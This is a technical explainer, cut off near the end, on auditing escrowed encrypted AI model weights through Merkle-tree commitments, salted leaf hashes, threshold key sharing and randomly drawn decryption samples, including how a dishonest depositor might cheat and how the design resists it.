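# Merkle commitments and sampled decryption audits of escrowed AI model weights

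## Escrowed weights and what an audit has to establish

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable for two or more others and hands it over when conditions they agreed on are met. Software vendors have long deposited source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt. An escrow of AI model weights does the same with the file that holds a trained model. A developer or a state stores an encrypted copy, and a group of key holders can open it together if somebody later cuts off the people who depend on the model. However, an encrypted file looks the same whether or not it contains the model. One way to check is a sampled audit, in which auditors decrypt a few randomly chosen pieces and compare them with values that the depositor published at the start.

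### The weights

A large AI model consists of a program and a set of numbers called weights. The program is short by the standards of modern software, but there are often hundreds of billions of weights. Training adjusts them in tiny steps until the program's output is useful. When someone uses the model, the program turns their text into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, to produce each piece of the answer. The same program with different weights is a different model, or produces gibberish.

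*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), describes the weights as "what amounts to a single computer file". It says that having this file is equivalent to having trained the model, without the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. This slightly overstates the case, since whoever has the file also needs the program and many specialised chips. Developers guard the file closely partly to protect their investment, but also because many safeguards against misuse are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could remove them and pass on the altered model. A developer therefore has good reason not to leave a readable copy with a foreign government, even a friendly one.

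Leading US developers mostly do not disclose the size of their models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a figure of 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026. At two bytes per weight, that comes to 5.6 terabytes (TB; one TB is a trillion bytes), though developers often store weights in one byte or less. A smaller example with simpler arithmetic is 1 TB of weights cut into N = 10,000 shards of 100 megabytes (MB) each. At two bytes per weight, the model has 500 billion weights and each shard holds 50 million of them, or 0.01% of the total.

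### The cut-off of June 2026

States without a leading AI developer of their own mostly use foreign models over the internet, on servers that the foreign developer controls. The developer or its government can end that use at any time, as the US government did in June 2026.

On 9 June the US company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later, a government order suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*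 (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

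Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". But allies may not have been the target. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration chose export controls as the strongest tool available for a domestic purpose and did not seriously consider the effects abroad. If so, good relations with Washington give allies little protection.

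Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Few states can afford to build their own frontier AI, so they recommend, among other things, that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. An escrow would back such a guarantee with a copy of the model.

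It is less clear whether escrow would have helped in June 2026. Fable 5 was three days old, so a deposit that the developer refreshed every few months would have held a predecessor, and the order did not restrict Anthropic's older models. The states that lost access would also have needed chips to run the weights they withdrew.

Sending weights abroad can also count as an export under the law. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but the legal authority behind it survived, and the government used that authority in June 2026. A US developer would probably need its government's consent to deposit weights abroad, and would need to get it before any dispute began. All this makes escrow look more useful against a long cut-off than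 against nineteen days without the newest model.

### Shards, keys and key holders

The depositor cuts the file of weights into shards, encrypts each shard under its own key and uploads the results. The storage can be ordinary because the shards are unreadable without the keys, and keeping copies in several countries is an inexpensive protection against fire or seizure. The decryption secret needs more care, so the depositor splits it among key holders, who might be the developer, the states that rely on the model and a neutral institution. In an emergency, they release all the keys. For an audit, they release only a few, such as the key to shard 4,711 of 10,000, and the other shards stay encrypted.

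Encryption uses a key, which is a long random number, to turn readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, and anyone with the key can reverse the step. The widely used AES-256 standard has a 256-bit key, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for any conceivable computer to try. The ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext, and without the key nobody can tell it from random bytes. A 100 MB shard of real weights and a 100 MB shard of zeros are therefore indistinguishable once encrypted.

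A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, the hash, from data of any length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a whole shard. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. A published hash therefore works as a commitment, because if the depositor later swaps the data, anyone who sees the new data can recompute the hash and notice. The hashes of 10,000 shards take up 320 kilobytes, and a hash tree condenses them into a single 32-byte value, the Merkle root.

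Threshold key sharing splits a secret into shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each key holder gets one point on the line. For example, if the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that numbers start again from 0 after 10, the depositor might pick the random slope 3 and hand out the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5) on y = 7 + 3x. The first two holders find the slope by subtracting 10 from 2, which gives −8, or 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from 10 to get the secret, 7. A holder with only one point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis, so every secret remains equally possible. For larger k, a random polynomial of degree k − 1 replaces the line, and real systems use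 a very large prime in place of 11.

Threshold schemes have practical weaknesses that the mathematics does not remove. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses using these schemes to reveal who is behind an AI agent, lists the burden of managing, renewing and recovering keys across institutions, and the risk that too few key holders are available when a legitimate request comes. It also notes that the key holders' independence depends on institutional arrangements, so the threshold adds little if one government appoints them all.

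### How a deposit can fail

No developer would agree to deposit its weights unencrypted, but encryption prevents the states relying on the deposit from seeing what they have. A developer that signs up under political pressure and worries about theft could easily upload a terabyte of random bytes instead. Nobody would notice until an emergency, when the developer may be bankrupt or under orders not to help. Honest depositors also make mistakes, and an untested deposit, like an untested backup, may turn out to be unusable. Decrypting everything would show whether the deposit is sound, but it would also give the auditors the whole model. Auditors therefore decrypt only a sample of the shards, although each one they open still discloses a little of the model.

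There are four main ways for a shard to be bad:

- The content is false. The shard decrypts properly, but what comes out is random bytes, part of an older or weaker model, or the right weights with some of the numbers altered.
- The key is wrong. The key holders combine their shares and get a key that does not open the shard. Someone may have mixed up two keys at the time of the deposit or during a later renewal, or handed out bad shares on purpose.
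- The shard is missing. The depositor never uploaded it, or the storage provider has lost or deleted it.
- The shard has suffered damage in storage. Disks decay, and encryption can magnify the harm: in the modes that check integrity, one flipped bit is enough for the decryption program to reject everything encrypted in the same operation, which may be the whole shard.

Some of these are much harder to find than others. An auditor can find missing and damaged shards without any key. If the depositor has also published hashes of the encrypted shards, the auditor can fetch all 10,000 and recompute the hashes without learning anything about the model. An auditor can detect a wrong key only by trying to decrypt. False content is harder still to detect, because a decrypted shard is a list of 50 million numbers, and a list from the wrong model can look just as plausible as one from the right model.

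An audit has to establish that the shards exist, that the key holders can decrypt them, that the contents match what the depositor committed to, and that the depositor committed to the reference model, which is usually the one the developer runs for its users. The last point needs evidence from outside the deposit, because a depositor who committed to junk data on the first day will pass every comparison with its own commitment.

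### Proposals so far

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any developer has put frontier weights into such an escrow, or that anyone has published a complete scheme for auditing one by sampled decryption. The parts exist in other fields. Cloud-storage protocols test whether a server still has a file by querying random blocks, and some blockchains use random sampling to check that data are available. The related problem of checking something its owner does not want to show has come up in data markets and arms control.

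The nearest precedent in software is Microsoft's April 2025 promise to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. Microsoft said it would give European partners the legal rights to use the copies if a court ever required it to suspend its services. It also said that an independent auditor would verify its European commitments, but it did not mention model weights or explain how anyone would check the repository.

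For AI models, researchers have mostly considered locks that several parties control. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) traces one version to a 2018 proposal by Martic and colleagues, in which each party holds a different part of the model's weights. In another version, every party has to apply its own key before anyone can read the model's results. Such locks need every party's agreement. This suits partners who want a veto, but it makes the locks unsuitable for guaranteeing supply, because a single refusal blocks use of the model.

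A threshold avoids this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a treaty under which nine founding states, including the United States, would build advanced AI together. If technically feasible, each state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require two thirds of the states (six of the nine) to agree. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Key holders in an escrow could use a similar scheme to keep a model available, though the note is a work in progress and its details are tentative.

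Other proposals rely on new hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body or several parties jointly control the keys. This might leave less room for false content, because the developer would no longer do the encrypting. But Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the chip redesign to take one to five years of research.

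*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes running the model on sealed, tamper-proof hardware in the dependent state. That state would have "irrevocable private black box access" but never hold a readable copy. If somebody builds such hardware and both sides trust it, there will be much less need for an escrow.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explicitly discusses escrow between states, but the deposit is money, other assets or computing power, which the United States would forfeit if it attacked a rival. One risk it raises is that a state with powerful AI could take its deposit back by force. The risk with weights is slightly different because the depositor keeps its own copy. It would gain nothing by recovering the escrowed copy, but might want to destroy it.

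Shared control over how a model is used has at least been tried. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, tested a method for evaluating frontier models with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A model and a confidential biology dataset went into a secure enclave, a sealed environment that issued certificates proving it had run only the code both sides had approved. This kept the weights from the institute and the dataset from Anthropic. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours, but the system would have to be scaled up to hold the largest frontier models.

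## How a hash tree commits a depositor to every shard

The depositor must publish a fixed reference for checking the decrypted shards before anyone knows which shards the auditors will draw. A list of all 10,000 shard hashes would work, but a hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, reduces that list to 32 bytes and still lets auditors check one shard at a time. The tree is easy to build, but choosing what to hash is harder, and a poor choice can reveal information about the model or let the depositor cheat.

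### Eight shards and one root

For example, a depositor with eight shards hashes each one with SHA-256 to get eight leaf hashes, h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes end to end and hashes each pair, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining. The same step gives h34, h56 and h78. The next level contains h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78), and the Merkle root is H(h1234 ‖ h5678). The depositor publishes the root and keeps the other 14 hashes.

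To check shard 3, auditors need the shard itself and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. They repeat the depositor's calculation along a single path:

1. Hash shard 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 ‖ h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 ‖ h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 ‖ h5678 and compare the result with the published root.

The auditors never see the other seven shards. If a single bit of shard 3 differs from what the depositor hashed, h3 and every hash above it will differ too.

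A dishonest depositor might try to pass off a false shard by supplying false sibling hashes with it. This would work only if two different shards at the same position led to the same root. Somewhere along the path, two different inputs would then have to give the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a collision for SHA-256.

Doubling the number of shards adds one sibling hash to each opening. A tree over 10,000 shards has 14 levels above the leaves, since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. An opening therefore contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which is negligible beside a 100 MB shard.

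When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the last one has no partner. The usual fix is to add a padding node, as Gan and Ghodsi (2025) describe in their paper on *Sentry*, a system that checks models as they load onto graphics chips (GPUs). Bitcoin's software repeats the last hash instead, which allowed two different lists of transactions to have the same root, and its developers had to patch this flaw in 2012. A depositor should publish the number of shards and the padding rule together with the root.

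Trees can also be wider. If each node has B children, an opening needs B − 1 sibling hashes per level, so with B = 64 the 10,000 shards need only three levels, but each opening needs 189 hashes. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) compares such trees with Verkle trees, which replace the hash at each node with an algebraic commitment that needs only one short proof per level. With 64 children per node, checking took about 17 seconds for the hash tree and 63 milliseconds for the Verkle tree. However, the Verkle trees tested depend on a trusted setup and on elliptic curves. Anyone who kept the secret from the setup could forge openings, and a large quantum computer could break the elliptic curves. A deposit may have to last for years, and the binary hash tree's 448-byte openings are already small, so the binary tree looks like the better choice here.

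### Binding and hiding

A commitment is binding if the person who made it cannot later open it to something else. For a list of shards, this has to hold at every position. Baser and colleagues define position-binding to mean that no attacker with realistic computing power can produce two different valid openings for the same commitment and position.

The binding of a Merkle root depends on collision resistance, which is a stronger requirement than preventing a thief from replacing somebody else's shard. The thief has to match a hash that already exists, while a depositor can prepare two versions of a shard in advance and adjust both until their hashes agree, which is much easier. For SHA-256, the best known way to find such a pair still takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. For the older SHA-1, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google found a pair in 2017 and published two different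 PDF files with the same hash. SHA-1 therefore no longer binds a depositor, though it might still stop a thief, because nobody has yet matched a given SHA-1 hash from scratch.

Binding starts only when the depositor publishes the root, and it applies to junk as much as to real weights.

A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the committed data until someone opens it. Collision resistance does not guarantee hiding, because a collision-resistant function could copy a few bytes of its input into its output. For SHA-256, cryptographers assume that the hash of an input nobody can guess looks like random bytes, and decades of attempts to disprove this have produced no evidence against it. The assumption does not cover inputs that someone can guess.

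### Guessable shards and salts

Nobody can guess 50 million unknown weights, but someone may already have a copy of the weights in some shards. If a developer trains a public model further but leaves one layer unchanged, a competitor can download the public model, cut it at the same places, hash each piece and compare the results with the leaf hashes. A match proves that the deposit contains that layer, and so reveals where the model came from, which the developer may want to keep secret. Someone offered stolen weights could also use the hashes to check that they are genuine before paying.

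Publishing only the root makes such guesses harder but does not rule them out, because every opening reveals some hashes of unopened data. In the example above, the opening of shard 3 includes h4, the plain hash of shard 4. Unsalted hashes also show which shards have stayed the same from one deposit to the next, so a rival might learn which layers the developer retrained.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) points out that structures like this hash tree typically aren't hiding, meaning that someone who guesses the committed data can check the guess against the commitment. The paper discusses commitments to training data, where a guesser may need only a single copyrighted text, but commitments to model weights have the same problem.

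For each shard, the depositor generates a new random 32-byte number, called a salt, and computes H(salt ‖ shard) instead of H(shard). To confirm a match, a competitor who has the right layer would then also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. Auditors who open a shard also receive its salt, so they can still recompute the hash. The commitment is still binding, because opening it with a different salt would require a collision.

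Every shard needs its own salt. If the depositor used one salt for the whole deposit, the first audit would disclose it and all the other shards would be open to guessing again. The salts also have to survive if the depositor disappears. The simplest way to ensure this is to put each salt at the front of its shard and encrypt them together, so that whoever decrypts the shard also gets the salt. For 10,000 shards this adds 320 kilobytes to the deposit.

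### Turning tensors into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, whereas a model consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. Programs can write the same tensor as bytes in many ways. One may store a matrix row by row and another column by column, and each may add its own file header, so two honest parties with identical weights could get different hashes. The same bytes can also stand for different numbers. The two bytes 3F 80 (in hexadecimal) mean 1.0 in the bfloat16 number format and 1.875 in float16, so a shard might match its hash and still be useless to someone who reads it in the wrong format.

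The depositor therefore needs a canonical serialization, a fixed rule that gives exactly one byte sequence for each model. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking results computed on somebody else's hardware, for example, sorts the tensors by name and makes each one a leaf. The leaf is the SHA-256 hash of the tensor's raw bytes together with its number type, shape and stride (the spacing of its entries in memory). A second tree, with its own root, covers the model's operations and how they connect. An escrow needs to cover this structure too, because the same weights in a different program are a different model.

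TAO's tensors vary greatly in size, so its leaves would not suit an audit that decrypts equal pieces. A more practical method for an escrow is to write all the tensors one after another in a fixed order and cut the result every 100 MB. A shard may then begin in the middle of a tensor, so auditors need a table of tensor names, types, shapes and positions to interpret it. That table describes the model's architecture, which the developer may also want to keep secret, so it should have its own encrypted shard. The tokenizer, the table that converts text into numbers, should also have its own encrypted shard, because the weights are of little use without it.

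### Positions and prefixes

The leaf should also contain the shard's number. Suppose auditors ask for shard 4,711 and receive shard 12 with a valid path to the root. If they check only that the path ends at the root, they will accept it, and a depositor with a single good shard could answer every request with it. Careful auditors would notice that the path's left and right turns don't match the position of shard 4,711, but a number in the leaf makes the check explicit and less dependent on the auditors' software.

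*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking whether a contractor trained a model as agreed, builds each leaf as H(i ‖ X_i), where X_i is the chunk at position i. The people who check the training verify each opened chunk at its expected position. Sentry also supports lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of all the pieces instead of arranging them in a tree. Because a sum does not depend on order, Gan and Ghodsi have to put the position into each hash before adding.

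Neither TAO nor OVIG uses salts in its leaves. TAO is mainly for models with public weights, and OVIG explicitly provides no privacy for data revealed in a dispute. An escrow can reuse their serialization and numbering but has to add its own hiding.

An inner node is the hash of 64 bytes, which are two hashes joined together. A depositor could present those 64 bytes as a very short shard, with a path one step too short, and the calculation would still produce the correct root. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, prevents this by adding a byte before hashing, with value 0 for leaves and 1 for inner nodes. Auditors who know that every shard is 100 MB and every path has 14 steps would catch the trick anyway, but the extra byte adds almost no work.

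### What goes into a leaf

So far each leaf has committed the depositor to one thing, the content of a shard. In an escrow there are also a ciphertext in storage and a key in the hands of the key holders, and a depositor could cheat with either. A better leaf for shard number i is

H(0 ‖ i ‖ H(ciphertext) ‖ H(key) ‖ H(salt ‖ plaintext)).

The hash of the ciphertext prevents a simple fraud. Without it, a depositor could commit honestly to the plaintext but upload random bytes and keep the real model. When the auditors drew 50 shards, the depositor could quickly encrypt the real versions of those 50 and put them into storage. All 50 would match the commitment, although the other 9,950 would still be random bytes. If the leaf contains the hash of the ciphertext, the stored file has to be the same one as on the first day.

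The keyless check of the storage also relies on this hash. To get from a stored ciphertext to the root, an auditor also needs the other two values in the leaf (64 bytes) and the 14 sibling hashes (448 bytes). The check discloses the plaintext hash of a shard that nobody has decrypted, which is why that hash needs its salt even though the leaf also contains an unguessable key.

The key holders can check a recovered key against its hash before anyone uses it. The hash needs no salt because the key is 256 random bits. The check also helps to assign blame. If the key and ciphertext both match their hashes but decryption fails, the depositor encrypted the shard incorrectly. If the key does not match, something is wrong with the shares, possibly because the depositor dealt bad ones.

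The plaintext hash is useful even though a fixed ciphertext and key already determine the decrypted output. The depositor computes it from the weights before encrypting them, so a fault in the encryption software shows up as a mismatch. When the depositor re-encrypts a shard under a new key, for example because the group of key holders has changed, the first two hashes change but the plaintext hash can stay the same. It is also the only one of the three that someone with the salt could compute from the model the developer actually runs; a later section covers that comparison.

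### One ciphertext with two keys

Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to the ciphertext so that the decryption program can reject anything altered. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2020) explains that authenticated ciphers do not generally guarantee that a wrong key will be rejected, because their designers never had that aim. An encrypted file may therefore have more than one working key. The tag protects against outsiders who do not know the key, but in an escrow the possible cheat is the depositor, who chose the keys.

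The cipher AES-GCM, which protects much of the traffic on the web, shows how this works. It divides the ciphertext into blocks of 16 bytes, c1 to cm, and treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The tag is

s + c1·u^(m+1) + … + cm·u² + ℓ·u,

where ℓ encodes the length, and u and s are secret values that the program derives from the key. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite field with 2^128 elements.) Someone who knows two keys knows both pairs of u and s. Requiring the same tag under both keys gives one linear equation in the blocks, so the depositor can fix all the blocks but one and solve for the last.

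A dishonest depositor could exploit this by encrypting a real shard under key A and changing one block to satisfy the equation. The change corrupts 16 bytes, or 8 of the 50 million weights, and even this is avoidable if the shard ends with some padding. Under key B, the same ciphertext decrypts to random bytes, and the program reports no error. The depositor first gives the key holders shares of key A, and the audits pass. When the shares are due for renewal, the depositor hands out shares of key B. A check of the storage finds nothing wrong because the ciphertext has not changed.

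Making both plaintexts meaningful is harder, but also possible. According to the notes for *Episode 10* of a cryptography podcast, the researchers built AES-GCM ciphertexts that decrypt to two valid files in many formats, including PDF documents and Windows programs.

The remedy is key-committing encryption, in which a ciphertext decrypts only under the key that produced it. Bellare and Hoang modified AES-GCM and a related cipher, AES-GCM-SIV, to give them this property without lengthening the ciphertext. Their extended versions also commit to the other inputs, including the nonce, a number that must be different for each encryption under the same key, and the associated data, an unencrypted header that the tag also protects. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*, by Menda, Len and colleagues, shows that other well-known schemes (CCM, EAX and SIV) fail to commit to all these inputs.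 A depositor should therefore store the nonce and header with the ciphertext and hash all three together.

The key hash in the leaf also rules out a second key, but only if people check the key against it before decrypting. In an emergency, someone may skip that step. A committing cipher adds little overhead, so it makes sense to use both the cipher and the hash.

### A single hash of the whole file

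A single hash of the entire plaintext weights file would be just as binding as a hash tree, but it would be useless for a sampled audit. SHA-256 processes its input in sequence, mixing each block into the result of the previous ones, so auditors would have to decrypt all 10,000 shards and read the file from beginning to end to check the hash.

A plain list of hashes can also commit a depositor to every shard. The depositor publishes the hash of the list, and auditors who have the list can check any shard against it. For 10,000 shards, the list is small enough to download in a moment. A tree becomes valuable when the pieces are smaller. If the depositor cuts 1 TB into 4-kilobyte pieces, the list has 250 million hashes and takes up 8 gigabytes, while an opening in the tree needs only 28 sibling hashes, or 896 bytes.

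Trees also reduce the work of updating a commitment, as Gan and Ghodsi note, because a change to one piece affects only the hashes on its path to the root. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses trees to re-verify only the parts of a model that have changed. This would help an escrow when the depositor replaces a damaged shard, but it would help little with a new version of the model, since training usually changes most of the weights and the salts should be new anyway.

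Computing the hashes is also practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues split large files into 1 GB chunks, hash the chunks in parallel and then hash the list of results. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds, while saving it took 4,151 seconds. The full 2,276 GB repository of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, took 1,941 seconds to hash. The disk was the bottleneck, and hashing can go much faster if the data are already in a GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi report speedups of up to 269 times over a conventional processor. A depositor has to hash both the plaintext and the ciphertext, which might take half an hour for 1 TB.

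### Signed models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models already publish hashes of their weights, mostly to protect users from tampered copies. In April 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with members from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification followed in June. Under OMS, the signer lists every model file, including configuration files and tokenizers, with its hash and puts one digital signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature ties the list to an identity, so the signer cannot disown it later. A depositor should sign its Merkle root for the same reason.

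CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this format. It suggests hashing portions of files separately for extremely large models, and mentions an optional root hash for the whole model. The documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists whole files and file shards as the units the program can hash, but not yet single tensors. The standard tools are already close to what an escrow needs, except that they publish unsalted hashes. The lack of salts would matter for a secret model, though it does no harm when everyone can download the weights.

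Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle platform on a prototype that automatically signs models on upload. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for open models, used an older signing feature.

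By default, the program records each signature in a public transparency log, a Merkle tree that only grows. This log would be especially useful for escrow because it assures users that they see the same version as everyone else. Without it, a depositor could give one root to the auditors and another to a state that relies on the deposit, and both would find that their checks succeed. A log entry would also prove that the root existed before the auditors drew their sample.

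Signatures on a model's released files do not always cover what people run. Many users run quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory and are often converted by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models in August 2026. None recorded the compiler and other technical settings used in the conversion, so an outsider could not reliably repeat it from the published information. Liu and Tsai then studied four repositories in detail and could not reproduce any of the main quantized files from that information alone. After they worked out a missing compiler setting, and in some cases the exact recipe for each tensor, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM chips.

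A compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. This difference can change the stored bytes and therefore every hash above them in the tree. If a depositor serves a quantized model but deposits the full-precision original, nobody can compare the two by their hashes without repeating the conversion exactly. The depositor can avoid this problem by committing to the exact bytes it loads onto its own servers.

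## One audit from the sealed deposit to the comparison

Once the depositor has encrypted 10,000 shards and built the hash tree over them, an audit of 50 shards goes like this:

1. The depositor signs the Merkle root and publishes it in a transparency log, together with the number of shards. Next to the ciphertexts it stores the hashes that make up the leaves, which take up 960 kilobytes.
2. The auditors announce a time for the draw. At that time a random seed, which nobody could have predicted, determines 50 shard numbers, and anyone can recompute the list.
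3. The key holders work out the list for themselves and send the auditors their shares of those 50 keys and no others.
4. The auditors fetch the 50 ciphertexts (5 gigabytes) from storage and check their hashes.
5. They combine the shares into keys, check the hash of each key and decrypt.
6. They hash each decrypted shard with its salt, rebuild the leaf, follow the path up the tree and compare the result with the published root.
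7. They record each shard as good or bad and destroy the plaintext.

After the first step, the auditors can and should proceed without the depositor's help, because the deposit has to work without that help in an emergency.

### Releasing 50 keys out of 10,000

Each shard has its own key because a single key for the whole deposit would let the auditors decrypt everything at the first audit. The depositor can derive all 10,000 keys from one master secret K using a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret and an input and returns bytes that look random to anyone without the secret. With HMAC, a common function of this kind, the key to shard 4,711 could be HMAC(K, 4711). Someone who has seen 50 keys cannot work out K or predict any of the other keys. The US standards institute publishes a standard for deriving keys with HMAC and two similar functions (NIST, 2022).

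The input should also include a deposit number. Otherwise, if the developer later refreshed the deposit and kept the same K, the keys from the first audit would open the same 50 positions in the new model.

If the key holders pooled their shares of K on one computer to derive 50 keys, whoever controlled that computer could derive the other 9,950 too. The simplest way to prevent this is for the depositor to split each shard key separately among the key holders. Each holder then keeps 10,000 shares of 32 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, and hands over only the 50 shares for the shards drawn. Deriving the keys from K then saves very little work, so the depositor might as well choose them at random.

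Sharing the keys separately makes errors harder to detect, though. A fault in the shares of K would affect every shard, so the auditors would notice it as soon as they tried to open one. With separate shares, any number of keys could be wrong, and opening 50 shards successfully is weak evidence against a few errors among the rest.

Key holders can also produce single keys from their shares of a master secret without putting the secret together. In identity-based encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to a label, such as a name or a date, and only the holder of a master secret can produce the key for that label. *tlock* (2023) applies this to a network whose members share the master secret and jointly sign one round number after another. The signature on a round number is also the key to everything encrypted to that number, so a sender can lock a file until a chosen time. In an escrow, the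 key holders would instead sign a label such as "deposit 7, shard 4,711".

drand (2023), the project behind the network's software, explains that the members deal new shares when somebody joins while the public key stays the same. A depositor would therefore not have to re-encrypt anything when the group of key holders changed. On the other hand, the scheme depends on elliptic curves and so, like Verkle trees, is vulnerable to quantum computers, while Shamir's shares are not. The network also broadcasts its keys to the world. Key holders in an escrow should send theirs only to the auditors, because anyone who has both the key and the ciphertext can read the shard.

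A master secret can also produce keys through a tree. *TimeCrypt* (2018), a system for encrypted data streams, derives two secrets from the one at the root, two more from each of those, and so on down to the bottom level, where the secrets are the keys. Anyone who has the secret at an inner node can derive every key below it, but two children's secrets reveal nothing about their parent's. This is useful for sharing a continuous stretch of data, but less useful for sharing 50 scattered shards.

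*Forget the Lineage* (2026) uses the same construction to erase items from an AI agent's memory. To destroy one key, the program deletes the secret that leads to it and keeps the siblings along the path, which still generate all the other keys. This property is a danger in escrow software. Auditors can safely receive the 14 sibling hashes from a Merkle tree with an opened shard, but the 14 siblings from a key tree of the same shape would let them decrypt the other 9,999 shards.

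### Drawing the sample

The depositor has to commit to the Merkle root before the 50 shard numbers are drawn. If it knew the numbers in advance, it could prepare 50 genuine shards, fill the other 9,950 with random bytes and build a valid tree over all 10,000.

Neither side should choose the sample alone. A depositor would pick shards it knows to be good, and auditors from a rival state might pick the ones they most want to read. One solution is for both to contribute to a random seed. The depositor chooses a random 32-byte number a, the auditors choose b, and each side publishes the hash of its number. They then reveal both numbers, check them against the hashes and compute the seed H(root ‖ a ‖ b). As long as one side chose at random and kept its number secret until both hashes were public, the other side cannot steer the seed. To get shard numbers, a program hashes the seed together with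 a counter, takes the remainder after dividing by 10,000 and adds 1. It repeats this with new counter values, skipping duplicates, until it has 50 different numbers.

However, whoever reveals last has an advantage. A depositor that has seen b can compute the sample and, if it contains a bad shard, claim to have lost a. If the parties then draw again, a depositor with a 5% chance of a harmless sample gets another 5% chance with each new draw. A depositor that does not reveal its number must therefore fail the audit. Auditors who withhold b are harder to deal with, because failing a sound deposit would punish the depositor for what the auditor did.

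A public randomness beacon avoids this problem and also keeps the depositor out of the audit. One such beacon is the League of Entropy, the network that *tlock* builds on. In March 2023, according to drand, 18 organisations were running more than 21 nodes, and over half of the nodes were needed to produce a value. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members cannot alter it. A few members cannot block it by refusing to sign, but a colluding majority could compute future values early. States worried about this could mix their own secret numbers into the seed, but then one of them would again be the last to reveal.

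The auditors have to name the beacon round beforehand. Any given shard appears in one sample out of 200, so an auditor who could pick the round afterwards would need to search only about 200 rounds to find one whose sample includes a shard they want.

If the parties derive the sample from the root alone, without a beacon, the depositor can also influence which shards are drawn. It can compute the sample privately before publishing the root and, if it dislikes the result, change the root and try again. Each new root takes only 15 hashes to compute, because the plaintext hash in a junk shard's leaf can be any 32 bytes if the depositor never intends to open that shard. If half the deposit is junk, only about one sample in 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) misses all of it. But a GPU can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so a developer with 10,000 GPUs could probably find a suitable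 root in about an hour.

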